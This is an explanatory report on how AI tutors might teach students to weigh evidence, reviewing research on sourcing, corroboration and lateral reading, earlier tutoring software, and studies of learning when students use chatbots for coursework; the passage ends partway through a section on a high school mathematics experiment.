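# Designing AI Tutors That Teach Students to Weigh Evidence

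## What it means to weigh evidence, and how experts and students differ

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches through conversation. A student types a question or an attempted answer, and the program replies. Most of today's AI tutors run on a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to give useful replies. ChatGPT and other chatbots are language models that people use through a chat window.

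AI tutors may not be able to teach students to judge evidence for themselves, because companies build the underlying models to answer questions. John Fea, a historian who retired in December 2025 after nearly 30 years of teaching, worries in an essay for the American Historical Association (2026) that AI tools give students conclusions before the students have had time to form questions. He doesn't want historians to reject the tools, which he thinks can help with translation or find patterns in research. But he expects them to end the kind of history teaching he spent his career on, in which students wrestle with uncertain documents and work out what to believe.

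Evidential reasoning is the ability to reach a judgment by weighing who says something, what else supports it and the circumstances in which they said it. Psychologists call passing mental work to an outside aid, such as a calculator or a shopping list, cognitive offloading. Most offloading is harmless, but it harms learning when students hand over the work they are supposed to learn to do. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a website is trustworthy and accepts the reply learns something about that website but probably gets no better at judging the next one.

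### The skills

Three of the skills that make up evidential reasoning come from research on how historians read. DiCostanzo et al. credit the educational psychologist Sam Wineburg with identifying them. Sourcing means asking who made a document, when, for whom and why, before relying on its contents. Corroboration means comparing independent sources to see where they agree and disagree. Two newspapers that copied the same press release are not independent, so they count as one source. Contextualization means placing a document in its time and circumstances to understand it.

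Weighing evidence on the web takes two more skills. Lateral reading means leaving a web page to find out from other sites who is behind it and whether its claim holds. Click restraint means reading the addresses and short extracts on a page of search results before choosing which result to open. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) described both in *Lateral Reading* after watching professional fact-checkers at work.

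### Did Pocahontas save John Smith?

A famous story from early American history shows what each skill adds. Captain John Smith was one of the first English settlers at Jamestown, Virginia. In the winter of 1607–08, the local people held him captive for some weeks and brought him before their ruler, Powhatan. Smith wrote two accounts of the meeting.

Smith writes in *A True Relation of Such Occurrences and Accidents of Note* (1608) that Powhatan "kindly welcomed" him with good words and great platters of food, and promised to free him within four days. The two men talked about geography, and Powhatan sent him home. Pocahontas appears only months later, when Powhatan, her father, sent the ten-year-old to the English fort to get some prisoners back. Smith gives a different account, in the third person, in *The Generall Historie of Virginia, New-England, and the Summer Isles* (1624). After a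 feast and a long consultation, Powhatan's men dragged him to two great stones, laid his head on them and stood ready with clubs "to beate out his braines". Then Pocahontas took his head in her arms and laid her own on top of it, and her father let him live.

Did the rescue happen? History lessons developed at Stanford put this question to high school students, according to Stanford Magazine's *History Detected*.

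Sourcing turns up something a hasty reader would miss. The 1608 text began as a letter to a friend in England, and the editors of Encyclopedia Virginia, who publish it online, note that it went to press without Smith's knowledge or permission. The man who published it signs his preface "I.H." and admits that the text reached him at second or third hand, that some copies had gone out under the name of one Thomas Watson, and that he held back a part he thought "fit to be private". So the missing rescue may be missing because I.H. cut it. (The archive's own label needs checking too. Its editors date the letter to 1607, but Smith's story runs on to a ship's departure in June 1608.)

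Corroboration starts with comparing the two texts. Both describe Smith's capture in a swamp, the compass that fascinated his captors, the feasts, Powhatan's offer of land, and the return to Jamestown, but the numbers are larger in the later one. In 1608 Smith describes ten chief men on each side of Powhatan's fire, with as many young women behind them, and an escort of four for his journey home. In 1624 he describes more than two hundred courtiers and twelve guides. The later book also adds an earlier brush with death, in which his captors tied him to a tree and prepared to shoot him until their leader held up the compass. In the 1608 version, the same leader responds to the gift of the compass with kind speeches and bread. The rescue is therefore one of several places where the story grew.

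None of this is full corroboration, because Smith wrote both texts, and their agreement shows only that he was consistent. He also wrote a third, a letter to Queen Anne that the selection titled *Captain John Smith* dates to 1617, and reprinted it in the 1624 book. The two Englishmen who had gone upriver with him were dead by the time he reached Powhatan's house, so no countryman could confirm or deny what happened there.

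Contextualizing Smith's accounts means considering his circumstances when he wrote each one. In 1608 he had come back without his two companions, and rivals at the fort blamed him for their deaths and wanted him off the governing council. He was also writing to England, whose money the colony needed, and he ends with hopes of peace and profitable trade. A man in that position might leave out a near-execution. Between the two accounts, as Learn4YourLife's *Did Pocahontas Save John Smith?* points out, Pocahontas became famous, visited England and died. By 1624 a story with her in it was worth telling, and she could not contradict it. The Humanities Institute's *John Smith* interprets the first book as Smith's defense of his conduct and the second as his attempt to make himself a legend.

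The argument that he hid the danger in 1608 has a weakness, though, because he told his friend about other dangers in that same text. Smith reports that a man came at him with a sword, and that his captors fed him so well he feared they meant to sacrifice him. In 1624 he adds that two days after the scene at the stones, Powhatan promised to esteem him as a son. This raises a third possibility, that Smith had sat through a ceremony and taken it for an execution.

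Students today are more likely to meet the story on a web page than in a seventeenth-century book. A student reading laterally would leave a page like Learn4YourLife's, search for who runs it, and then look for the original texts. Click restraint would help the student pick those texts out of search results about the Disney film. The page's main factual claim holds up, since the 1608 text, which anyone can read in full, has no rescue in it. Either the only witness left the rescue out of that first printed version or someone else cut it, and the book in which he did tell the story exaggerates other details too. A careful student could conclude that there is good reason to doubt the story but no proof that he made it up.

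### Historians and high school seniors read about Lexington

An early experiment by Wineburg gives some idea of how many students would get that far unaided. In *Historical Problem Solving* (1991), he had eight historians and eight high school seniors think aloud while they studied documents and pictures about the Battle of Lexington, the first fighting of the American Revolutionary War, in April 1775. According to his later account for the American Historical Association (1992), they read eyewitness reports, diary entries, a deposition, and a passage each from a school textbook and Howard Fast's novel *April Morning*. He picked documents that contradicted one another, so there was no right answer to find.

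These were strong students who had taken four years of history, had an average grade of 3.5 out of 4 and had done well on questions that at least two-thirds of a national sample missed. Four of the eight historians specialized in fields other than the Revolution, such as medieval Islam or Japan, and averaged 35 percent on a quiz of names and events from a school textbook. Better recall of the facts therefore cannot be the main reason for what Wineburg saw next.

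The historians almost always looked first to see who had written a document. The students usually read from the first word to the last and treated the author's name as one more piece of information at the end. One historian caught himself relying on a detail about the colonists standing in "regular order", flipped back through the pile, found that it came from Fast's novel and burst out laughing. A student who had at first been wary of the novel ended up with details from it in his picture of the battle because he had lost track of where they came from.

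Wineburg then asked the historians and students to rank the documents by trustworthiness. The historians' rankings correlated with one another at .65 on average, and the students' at .14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. All eight historians ranked a British officer's diary first or second, and no student ranked it that high. In the diary, the officer admitted that he had lost control of his troops, which an officer has little reason to invent.

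The historians and students disagreed most sharply over the textbook. *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991) reprints the passage, in which American farmers "stood their ground" and the English fired a volley. Eyewitnesses on both sides contradict the claim that the farmers stood their ground. The historians ranked the textbook last for trustworthiness, below the novel, while three students put it at or near the top. One of them, whom Wineburg calls Darrel, had perfect grades and trusted the textbook most because it was "just reporting the facts". No student remarked that the author first calls the colonists "embattled farmers", then "rebels" in quotation marks, and finally "patriots".

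Darrel's reading also shows how knowledge can get in the way of contextualization. Soon after the battle, the colonial leader Joseph Warren wrote to Benjamin Franklin that the colonists were still loyal subjects of the king. Because Darrel knew that the Declaration of Independence came a year later, he decided that the colonists must have wanted independence all along and that Warren was being a hypocrite. One of the historians, a medievalist who did badly on the quiz, saw that Warren was separating the king from the king's government and asked what Warren hoped this would achieve with readers in England.

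Wineburg's study had only sixteen participants, and talking aloud while reading is unnatural, as he concedes. The historians were also older and had spent years in graduate school, so comparing them with students cannot show which part of their training made the difference. The study does show fairly convincingly that students can get good grades in history and know many facts, yet still not ask whose account they are reading.

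### Fact-checkers, historians and undergraduates online

Historians are good at sourcing, but they mostly didn't do well on the web in a study by Wineburg and McGrew. The researchers asked 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford undergraduates to search live websites as they normally would, and recorded their screens and spoken thoughts.

One task used an article on minimumwage.com whose author argues that raising wages in the United States to Danish levels would raise food prices and reduce jobs. The site's "About" page names its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organization. Berman and Company, a Washington public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute, but neither website mentions this. Participants had five minutes. Those who had not reached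 the institute's site by then got a hint that someone else paid for minimumwage.com, and three more minutes to find out who. Wineburg and McGrew scored the answers from 0, for judging by surface features, to 4, for identifying the public relations firm.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before the hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average time to find the Employment Policies Institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
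| Share who found Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find Berman, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The last row makes the slower groups look faster than they were, because it leaves out everyone who never found the institute. The undergraduates' average time to find it falls after the five-minute mark, which means that most of them needed the hint. Before the hint, 80 percent of the undergraduates had spent no time looking into who was behind the site.

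One fact-checker looked at the article for six seconds before clicking on "About". She opened the institute's site in a new tab and called its bland description of itself "profoundly not helpful". Then she searched for the institute's name, skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a site that tracks such groups, where she read that the institute was a front for a public relations firm. To check the claim, she followed the footnote to a radio story and searched that page for the institute's name. This took a little over two minutes, and she had barely read the original article. One of the historians had the right idea and opened a new tab to search for the site, but she typed its name with a space in the wrong place and got a page of results from the organization she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site.

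In a second task, participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group of a few hundred that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, but half the historians wavered and 60 percent of the students chose the College. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the references in the College's article as a point in its favor. Students liked its abstract, official-sounding name, bullet points and lack of advertising.

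The fastest group was not always the most accurate. When the task was to find out who had paid for a California lawsuit, the students found a name fastest, in 1 minute 42 seconds on average, and the fact-checkers were slowest, at 2 minutes 8 seconds. The fact-checkers spent the extra time scanning the search results before clicking on one, and confirming the name in a second source. Their answers averaged 3.6 on a scale of 0 to 4, while the students' averaged 2.3.

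Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that small samples exaggerate differences and that other websites might have given other results. The time limits probably also suited the fact-checkers, who work to deadlines. Two of the historians searched much as the checkers did, so being a historian does not prevent it. Still, the gaps are wide, and the historians had trouble even though they knew to ask who was behind a document. A paper document usually names its source, but a website's owners can write whatever they like about themselves, so readers have to leave the site to check.

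### A national sample

Small studies of unusual people can't tell us how well ordinary teenagers weigh evidence. *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,446 American high school students, in what it describes as the largest investigation of its kind. The students came from 14 states, according to The Fulcrum, and matched the country's high school population demographically. Between June 2018 and May 2019 they worked through six tasks with a live internet connection, so they could look up anything they wanted.

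In one task, high school students watched a grainy Facebook clip of poll workers stuffing ballot boxes. *In the age of fake news, Stanford study finds high schoolers unskilled* (The Almanac, 2019) reports that captions placed the scenes in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Arizona during the 2016 Democratic primaries. The footage was from Russia. *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, by the Stanford History Education Group, found that 52 percent of the students called the clip strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because random guessing would have produced a similar result and some students who rejected the video may have done so for bad reasons. It is more telling that only three of more than 3,000 students found out where the video came from, although the fact-checking site Snopes had exposed it in a 2016 article.

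Breakstone and colleagues gave students six tasks, and 90 percent received no credit on four of them. Ninety-six percent never learned that a website promising factual reports about climate science had ties to the fossil fuel industry. Two-thirds could not tell news stories from advertisements on *Slate* magazine's homepage. The students relied on a site's look, its web address, its "About" page and the amount of information on it, much the same signs that misled the Stanford undergraduates.

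There are reasons for caution. Teenagers may not try their hardest on a test that doesn't count toward a grade, and the survey shows what students did without prompting, which may be less than they could do. Wineburg also worked on all three studies, and the Stanford group behind the survey (now the Digital Inquiry Group) publishes free lessons meant to fix the problem it measured. Wineburg and McGrew do cite some independent support, a 2010 study in which Eszter Hargittai and colleagues watched over a hundred college students search online and found that most relied on Google's ranking to decide which sites to trust.

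### Why fluent text is hard to judge by appearance

This research on websites predates ChatGPT, but a chatbot's replies have by default the features that people in these studies relied on: clear headings, bullet points, correct spelling, no advertisements, a calm and knowledgeable tone, and sometimes a list of references. These features were poor signs of quality on the web, but they varied at least a little from site to site. They hardly vary among a chatbot's replies, so a student who judges by appearance can't tell a well-founded paragraph from an unfounded one.

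People are often advised to be suspicious when something a chatbot writes sounds fishy. Wineburg and Ziv (2024) object in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?* that students are the people least able to tell, because they are still learning the subject. When one of the two asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, it replied that an unknown British soldier fired the first shot and that two or three British soldiers died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died, but neither mistake would sound wrong to a 16-year-old. The chatbot used a 2024 model, so its errors are weak evidence about today's models.

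The form of the text has not changed. Wineburg argued that his seniors trusted the textbook because textbooks read as though nobody had written them. He cites a 1984 comparison by Avon Crismore, a specialist in discourse analysis, who found that historians' writing is full of words like "perhaps" and "suggests" while most textbooks leave them out. A chatbot's prose also lacks a visible author, and it replies to the student personally. When a student asks who wrote the paragraph, for whom and why, there is no good short answer. In *Are You Digitally Smarter Than a 5th Grader?*, an interview with Hess, Wineburg compares such text to a green smoothie that blends a Facebook post, a research report and a line of satire, and he argues that this weakens the link between a claim and its evidence. Corroboration also becomes harder, because two sentences that seem to support each other may come from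 a single source, or from none.

Chatbots can search the web and attach links to their answers, which helps if the student opens the links. The historians who took a reference list as a reason to trust the College of Pediatricians show that people can be reassured by sources they haven't checked.

More accurate models will largely solve this problem for a student who only wants the facts about Lexington, but they may make it worse for one who is supposed to be learning to judge evidence. Judging a paragraph by how it sounds will work nearly every time, so the student will have little reason to try anything harder. Suppose the student asks whether Pocahontas saved John Smith, and the chatbot correctly replies that historians have doubts and that the 1608 account doesn't mention a rescue. The student now has a good answer but hasn't read the account's preface, in which I.H. admits to leaving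 something out.

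## How these skills were taught before chatbots

Sourcing and corroboration are hard to teach partly because nobody can see them happen. Someone watching Wineburg's historians read about Lexington couldn't have seen how they judged the sources. In 1989 the researchers Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed a method called cognitive apprenticeship to address this problem. AFT's *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article for teachers from the American Federation of Teachers, compares the method with the way people used to learn trades. An apprentice tailor can watch a garment take shape, but a student can't follow a teacher's doubts about a paragraph unless the teacher says them out loud.

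### Cognitive apprenticeship

Cognitive apprenticeship has four parts. In modeling, the teacher does the task in front of the students and explains each decision, which American Educator's *"Cognitive Apprenticeship" Revisited* (2020) calls thinking aloud. A scaffold is temporary help that lets students do something they can't yet do alone, ranging from doing most of the task for them to giving an occasional hint. Fading means withdrawing the scaffold step by step until students work without it. Coaching continues throughout, as the teacher chooses tasks, watches the students work and tells them what to fix.

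In a lesson on John Smith's two accounts of Powhatan, the teacher might put the 1608 text on the screen and, before reading the story, wonder aloud who its editor, I.H., was, how he got hold of a private letter and what he cut from it. Pairs of students then question the 1624 book the same way while the teacher listens. If a pair goes straight to the story of the clubs and stones, the teacher prompts them to check when Smith wrote the passage and who had died by then.

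The scaffold could be a chart like the one in the Stanford History Education Group's *Historical Reading Skills* (2019). For sourcing, it lists six questions, such as who wrote the document and why, and four unfinished sentences, including "I think the audience is" and "I do/don't trust this document because". Students also have to guess what the author will say before they read, so they can't skip the name and date. Over the following weeks, the teacher would take away the unfinished sentences, then the questions, and finally the chart.

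A chart of sentence starters can't replace coaching. A student can complete "I trust this document because" with "it looks official," and someone has to notice that this is a bad reason.

Some of the best early evidence for the method came from reading lessons. Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown developed reciprocal teaching for students who could read the words but didn't understand the text. A small group reads a paragraph silently, then one student plays the teacher by asking a question about it, summarizing it, clearing up anything difficult and predicting what comes next. The real teacher helps only as much as necessary. If a student can't think of a question, the teacher suggests starting with "why", and if that fails, asks one and has the student rephrase it. The AFT article reprints a session on crows in which a girl named Chantel insists that the text has no questions in it. The teacher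 moves on, comes back later to ask Chantel what the second paragraph is about, and then turns a classmate's remark that crows "do things like people do" into a question for the group.

In classroom groups of four to seven, comprehension scores rose from about 40 percent to 80 percent. But these lessons taught students to understand a text, and a student can understand a text and still believe something false in it.

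### Reading Like a Historian

*Reading Like a Historian* (Reisman, 2012) tested the approach in history classes. The six-month experiment involved 236 eleventh-graders at five San Francisco high schools. Some classes used lessons built around historical documents, and the others had their usual history teaching.

Earlier reformers had asked teachers to give up lecturing and quizzing, but most teachers had carried on as before. In *Document Based Lesson*, Reisman explains that her team tried to work with those habits. In every lesson, the teacher first gave some background, perhaps with a short lecture or a page of the textbook. Students then read a few documents, shortened and simplified for weak readers, to answer one question about the past, and the class discussed their interpretations.

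The students in the document classes did better on all four of Reisman's measures: historical thinking, use of the same strategies on present-day issues, factual knowledge and general reading comprehension. The result for factual knowledge matters because history teachers often worry that time spent on documents will leave their students knowing less history.

Reisman did not assign students to classes at random, so the groups may have differed from the start, although her analysis adjusted for earlier differences. She also helped design the lessons she was testing. Because the lessons combined background teaching, simplified documents, modeling and discussion, the experiment can't show which of these produced the results. A teacher who copied only the worksheets might get much weaker results.

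### Lateral reading lessons

The Stanford group then tried to teach students to search the way fact-checkers do. Its first attempt was a pilot with six teachers and 441 students at an urban public high school on the West Coast. Scores rose regardless of which of two versions of the test students took first, but there was no comparison group. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues write in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* that the main lesson of the pilot was to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly. They rewrote the course to spend more of its time on lateral reading.

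The third lesson in the rewritten course contrasts lateral reading with "vertical" reading, which means staying on a page and judging it by its features. The class first looks at the Against Malaria Foundation's website. The teacher deliberately reads it badly, remarking that the address ends in .com, the design is plain, the text consists of short bullet points and there are red donation buttons. The plan uses the word "demonstrating" for this instead of "modeling" because students aren't supposed to copy it. The teacher then asks what the class has learned about the organization, and the answer is nothing. Groups of students next search for it on other sites and find that GiveWell, which rates charities, considers it highly cost-effective.

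The second example is a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, that cites a specific fact and links to an article. This time the features look good, but the students' searches turn up warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration in 2005, 2006 and 2011 about illegal claims for his company's products.

The pairing is clever because the two examples' appearances mislead in opposite directions. If both had been frauds, students could have passed by distrusting everything. As a scaffold, students get a worksheet with questions such as who is behind the information and which sources they used to find out. They also have to explain how they know those sources are good.

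In the full trial, reported in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) trained high school teachers, who then taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a government course that the district required. Some of the 499 students were in classes that took the lessons, and the others were in regular classes. The tests before and after used the same questions with different material. In one task, for example, students had to choose between a well-sourced Wikipedia entry on gun control and a National Rifle Association broadside on Duke University's website.

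Students who took the six hours of lessons improved significantly more than those who didn't. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, their average score on a test of spotting dubious websites doubled, but only to half the possible points.

The strength of the comparison depends on how the researchers formed the groups. The 2021 paper describes a matched design, in which they pick comparison classes that resemble the ones taking the lessons. But in their summary of *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, the researchers call the analysis "cluster-randomized", which normally means assigning whole classes or schools by chance. Random assignment would be stronger evidence, since matched classes can differ in unmeasured ways, such as the teacher's enthusiasm. It is safer to treat the study as matched.

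Other classrooms have had similar results. Ninth-grade biology and world geography teachers taught lateral reading as part of their own subjects, using cognitive apprenticeship, and *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum* (2022) reports significant growth among 574 students. The students were tested before and after the lessons, so some of the growth could come from practice at taking the test. In Canada, 2,278 middle and high school students took a course on lateral reading and tracing claims back to their original context. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues compared 316 of them with 287 students in the same teachers' other classes, which at least rules out the explanation that better teachers had signed up for the course. Wineburg told Hess, in *The High-Speed Connection between Digital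 Literacy and Civic Engagement*, that researchers in Sweden, Germany and Italy had also found gains.

Scores can't show how students reached their answers. A student may reject a website because a search turned up its funders, or because the font looked unprofessional. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), published in the *American Educational Research Journal*, studies how students reason about sources and claims during lateral reading lessons. In class discussion, a teacher would hear students fall back on a site's looks or web address, or on two social media cues that Wineburg and colleagues also warn about in their lesson plan: a large following and an author's flattering description of himself. Many students already use these cues as rules for judging websites, so teachers have to persuade them to drop their old method as well as teach them a new one. The International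 Life Sciences Institute, one of the Stanford researchers' examples, has a .org address and says its mission is science that improves health, but a few seconds of searching reveals that giant food corporations back it.

The curriculum now covers chatbots too. In Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims*, students learn how chatbots produce information and then read laterally to check what a chatbot has told them.

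### Software that taught sourcing

Some researchers used computers for part of this teaching long before language models. *The Sourcer's Apprentice* (Britt, Perfetti and colleagues, 2000) describes a program in which students investigated a historical controversy by reading a set of documents. They filled in note cards on who had written each document and what it said, and the program gave them immediate feedback.

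Britt and Aglinskas (2002), in *Improving Students' Ability to Identify and Use Source Information*, first confirmed that high school and college students who read several documents did not pay attention to the sources on their own. They then ran three evaluations of the program, comparing its users with students who had ordinary class activities or a textbook-style version of the same content. The textbook comparison helps separate the effect of practicing with sources from the effect of learning the history. Students who had used the program did better at sourcing, corroboration and contextualization on a transfer test, which required them to apply the skills to something new. Their essays also cited more sources and connected them better.

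A follow-up program commented on essays, checking for plagiarism, quotations without a citation, missing citations and a failure to connect material from different sources. Britt, Wiemer-Hastings and colleagues (2004), in *Using intelligent feedback to improve sourcing and integration in students' essays*, found that it identified sourcing and integration problems about as well as human raters did. Students who got its feedback added more explicit citations than students who got a general reminder about sources or a plain request to revise. This is useful, but citation is only the visible part of sourcing. A student can cite I.H.'s edition of Smith's letter correctly without wondering what I.H. left out, and the software of the time had no good way to detect that.

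SEEK (Source, Evidence, Explanation and Knowledge) Web Tutor, from the University of Memphis, prompted college students while they browsed. *Agent Technologies Designed to Facilitate Interactive Knowledge Construction* (Graesser, Jeon and Dufty, 2008) describes an experiment in which students had about an hour to research why Mount St. Helens erupted before writing an essay on it. They started from an imitation Google results page that listed sites from organizations such as NASA and *Scientific American* along with sites that blamed the stars, the moon or oil drilling.

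The tutor intervened at three points. A "hint" button on the results page played a spoken reminder of the goal and advice to read reliable sites. After a student had spent 20 seconds on a site, a pop-up window prompted them to rate its reliability and justify the rating. When the student left, another window opened with five questions, including who had written the site, what explanation it offered for eruptions and what support it gave for that explanation. Each had its own hint button. Students randomly assigned to a comparison group browsed the same sites without any of these features.

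The tutor made almost no difference. Its users were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones, spent no more of their time on the reliable ones, and did no better at judging 30 statements about plate tectonics true or false. They did use more causal words, such as "cause" and "explanation", in their essays, but this was the only one of dozens of measures that favored the tutor, so it could easily be luck.

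Graesser and colleagues concluded that one hour was too short and that students might need dozens. They also said that a critical stance, their term for the habit of questioning information, might be impossible to train even in hundreds of hours. But a simpler version of the same training had worked in under an hour. In *Teaching Students to Evaluate Source Reliability during Internet Research Tasks*, Sanchez, Wiley and Goldman put the SEEK questions on ordinary web pages and a worksheet. Sixty undergraduates ranked six websites by how trustworthy they were on the safety of the Atkins diet. Half of them got the training, which ended with students comparing their rankings with those of ten invented experts and working out why they differed. Several days later, everyone came back to research the volcano without help.

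| On the volcano task | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the reliable sites (1 = most reliable, 7 = least) | 2.21 | 2.59 |
| Average rank of the unreliable sites | 5.80 | 5.38 |
| Correct causal ideas in the essay | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Misconceptions in the essay | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Gain on a test of volcano concepts | 2.4 | 0.77 |

Effect sizes make results like these easier to compare by expressing the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Based on the published test statistics, the trained students' advantage was about 0.76 standard deviations in separating good sites from bad and about 0.5 on the test of volcano concepts. These are respectable effects for an hour's work. With only 30 students in each group, though, most of the differences only just reached statistical significance, so the true effects could be a good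 deal smaller.

One plausible reason the worksheet succeeded where the purpose-built tutor failed is feedback. Sanchez and colleagues' students saw how their judgments differed from an expert's and had to explain the difference. The pop-ups in the SEEK Web Tutor, as Graesser and colleagues describe them, collected students' ratings and reasons but gave no feedback on their quality. Timing may also have mattered, because the worksheet group practiced on one topic and was tested on another, while the tutor's users had to learn the method and study the volcano in the same hour. Neither study isolates these factors, so these explanations are guesses.

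AutoTutor, another program from the same laboratory, shows why feedback was so hard to provide. It taught physics and computer literacy through typed conversation, comparing what a student wrote with lists of expected good answers and expected mistakes, then choosing a hint. Across 15 experiments, its users gained about 0.8 standard deviations on average. But it couldn't interpret an answer that matched nothing on its lists. This limit matters less for Newton's third law, which has a short list of right answers, than for a student's reasons for distrusting a website, which could be almost anything and will include some good ones that did not occur to the programmer.

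AutoTutor also had almost no advantage (0.07 standard deviations) over reading a short script that answered the same questions. The tests covered physics and computing, where a concise explanation contains what the student needs to know. It doesn't follow that telling students which sites are reliable would teach them to judge sites.

None of these studies, in classrooms or on computers, compared fading scaffolds with permanent ones. The case for fading rests on the logic of apprenticeship and on programs such as reciprocal teaching, where fading was one of several components.

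### Does it depend on knowing the subject?

Some cognitive psychologists, including Daniel Willingham, doubt that schools can teach critical thinking as a general skill. In their view, people reason well about subjects they know a lot about, and a lesson in how to think about one subject does little for their thinking about another. A school that accepted this would teach history and science and expect good judgment to follow. The AFT article partly supports this view, calling reading, writing and mathematics particularly suitable for cognitive apprenticeship because they rest on relatively few facts, unlike chemistry or history. But it also says that students in fact-heavy subjects need to practice the reasoning.

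The objection is strongest for contextualization, which requires background knowledge from outside the document, as DiCostanzo, Discenza and colleagues point out in *Decoding How Undergraduate Students Contextualize History Documents*. A student can't learn from a list of questions that Pocahontas was famous by 1624. This may be why students find the skill so difficult. That difficulty led De La Paz, Wissinger and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies that promote historical reasoning and contextualization*, to compare two ways of teaching it to 231 advanced high school students. Reisman's lessons began with background teaching, so her results don't count against the objection. They suggest that knowledge and strategies can be taught together without harming the learning of either.

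Sourcing depends less on knowledge of the topic, and Wineburg's medievalist could do it while knowing little about the Revolution. Corroboration falls somewhere in between. Anyone can notice that Smith's two books disagree, but deciding which is more likely to be right takes some knowledge of Virginia in 1608.

Lateral reading gets around the problem by relying on other people's knowledge. A student who knows nothing about malaria nets can find out what GiveWell thinks of the charity, but has to know that GiveWell is worth listening to. When Hess asked Wineburg what happens when two people trust different sources, Wineburg agreed that this was a challenge and recommended reading widely. Students therefore still need knowledge, but it is knowledge of newspapers, agencies, lobby groups and reference works, which they can use whether the topic is malaria, minimum wages or volcanoes.

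The training in Sanchez and colleagues' experiment carried over from a topic about a diet to one about a volcano, which contradicts a strict version of the objection. The SEEK Web Tutor's failure fits the objection better, but an hour of pop-ups without feedback is a poor test of whether the skill can be taught. The transfer in the successful studies was fairly narrow. Sanchez and colleagues' students ranked search results both times, and the Stanford students answered the same questions before and after the lessons. It is harder to tell whether students would check a source at home without being asked. Reisman's measure of reasoning about present-day issues tested broader transfer than most, but students still knew they were being tested.

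The objection is therefore about right for contextualization but too pessimistic for sourcing and lateral reading, at least on recognizable tasks. The clearest figures on how long such skills last come from reciprocal teaching. In a pilot with individual poor readers, comprehension scores rose from 15 to 85 percent after about twenty sessions. Six months later they had slipped to 60 percent, and a single session brought them back to 85. In a later study with pairs of students, scores hardly changed in the eight weeks after training. Students practice reading comprehension at school every day, but they don't check a website's funders that often, so evidential reasoning may well fade faster. The volcano task came only several days after the training, so it doesn't measure long-term retention.

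## What happens to learning when a chatbot does the coursework

Most of the lessons that worked before chatbots had students make a judgment themselves and then find out how good it was. A student with a chatbot can skip the judgment, and may well get a better mark by doing so.

Homework marks can rise while learning falls because they measure the student and the chatbot together. An unaided test, taken without the AI on material students haven't seen before, measures the student alone. Suppose a student who can solve six problems out of ten by herself hands in ten correct solutions with a chatbot's help. She may have tried all ten and then used the chatbot to understand the four she got wrong, which gave her plenty of practice and some teaching. If she instead pasted in all ten, she got the same homework score without any practice or teaching.

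People usually get better at working something out by doing it, not by reading how someone else did it. Reading a clear solution also feels like understanding, so students may not notice what they have missed. But too little help also does harm, because a student stuck on the first step of a proof gets no practice. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this trade-off the assistance dilemma in 2007, when tutoring software could give only the hints its programmers had written. A chatbot can supply almost any amount of help, and the student decides how much.

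### Which work a student can safely hand over

The worry about chatbots, as Kontorovich and Wallach (2026) put it in *What the submission does not show*, is that students will offload the work a task was designed to make them do. Whether a request is harmless therefore depends on what the assignment is for. In a sourcing lesson on John Smith's 1608 letter, a student might ask a chatbot to modernize the spelling, which leaves more time for wondering what I.H. cut. But if the student asks whether the letter is trustworthy, the chatbot does the work the lesson was meant to teach. In a course on seventeenth-century English, the student could ask the chatbot about trustworthiness but would need to work through the spelling without it.

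The amount of help matters too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "answer offloading" for asking for the complete answer rather than how to approach the problem. In older tutoring programs, students who clicked through the hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less. Experts may be affected too. The paper cites a study in which experienced doctors, after months of doing colonoscopies with an AI's help, found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it.

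Teachers can't reliably see any of this in the finished work. Kontorovich and Wallach studied 23 first-year linear algebra students who were allowed to use language models for homework, and compared 59 of their chat logs with what they handed in. One student, Hanna, had to prove or disprove that any square matrix is the sum of an upper triangular and a lower triangular matrix. Her submission was nearly a copy of the model's solution, and another student could have handed in the same page after a single request. But before adopting the solution, Hanna had asked about two terms she didn't understand and had asked the model to check a conjecture of her own.

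The logs also suggest that offloading isn't a fixed trait. Of the 15 students who completed all three homework tasks, ten changed their main way of using the model between tasks, for instance from having it solve the problem to having it explain or check something. That is encouraging for assignment designers, but the study is small and didn't measure what the students learned.

### A plain chatbot and one with teachers' hints

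Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the best-known experiment on the question in 2025, as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In mathematics lessons, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced problems on a topic their teacher had just gone over, then took an exam on it without AI. Some practiced with a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Others used a tutor that ran on the same model, but its instructions included the correct solutions, teacher-written hints and an order not to give the answer away. A control group had only their usual books and notes.

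During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group, which had no AI, and students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group.

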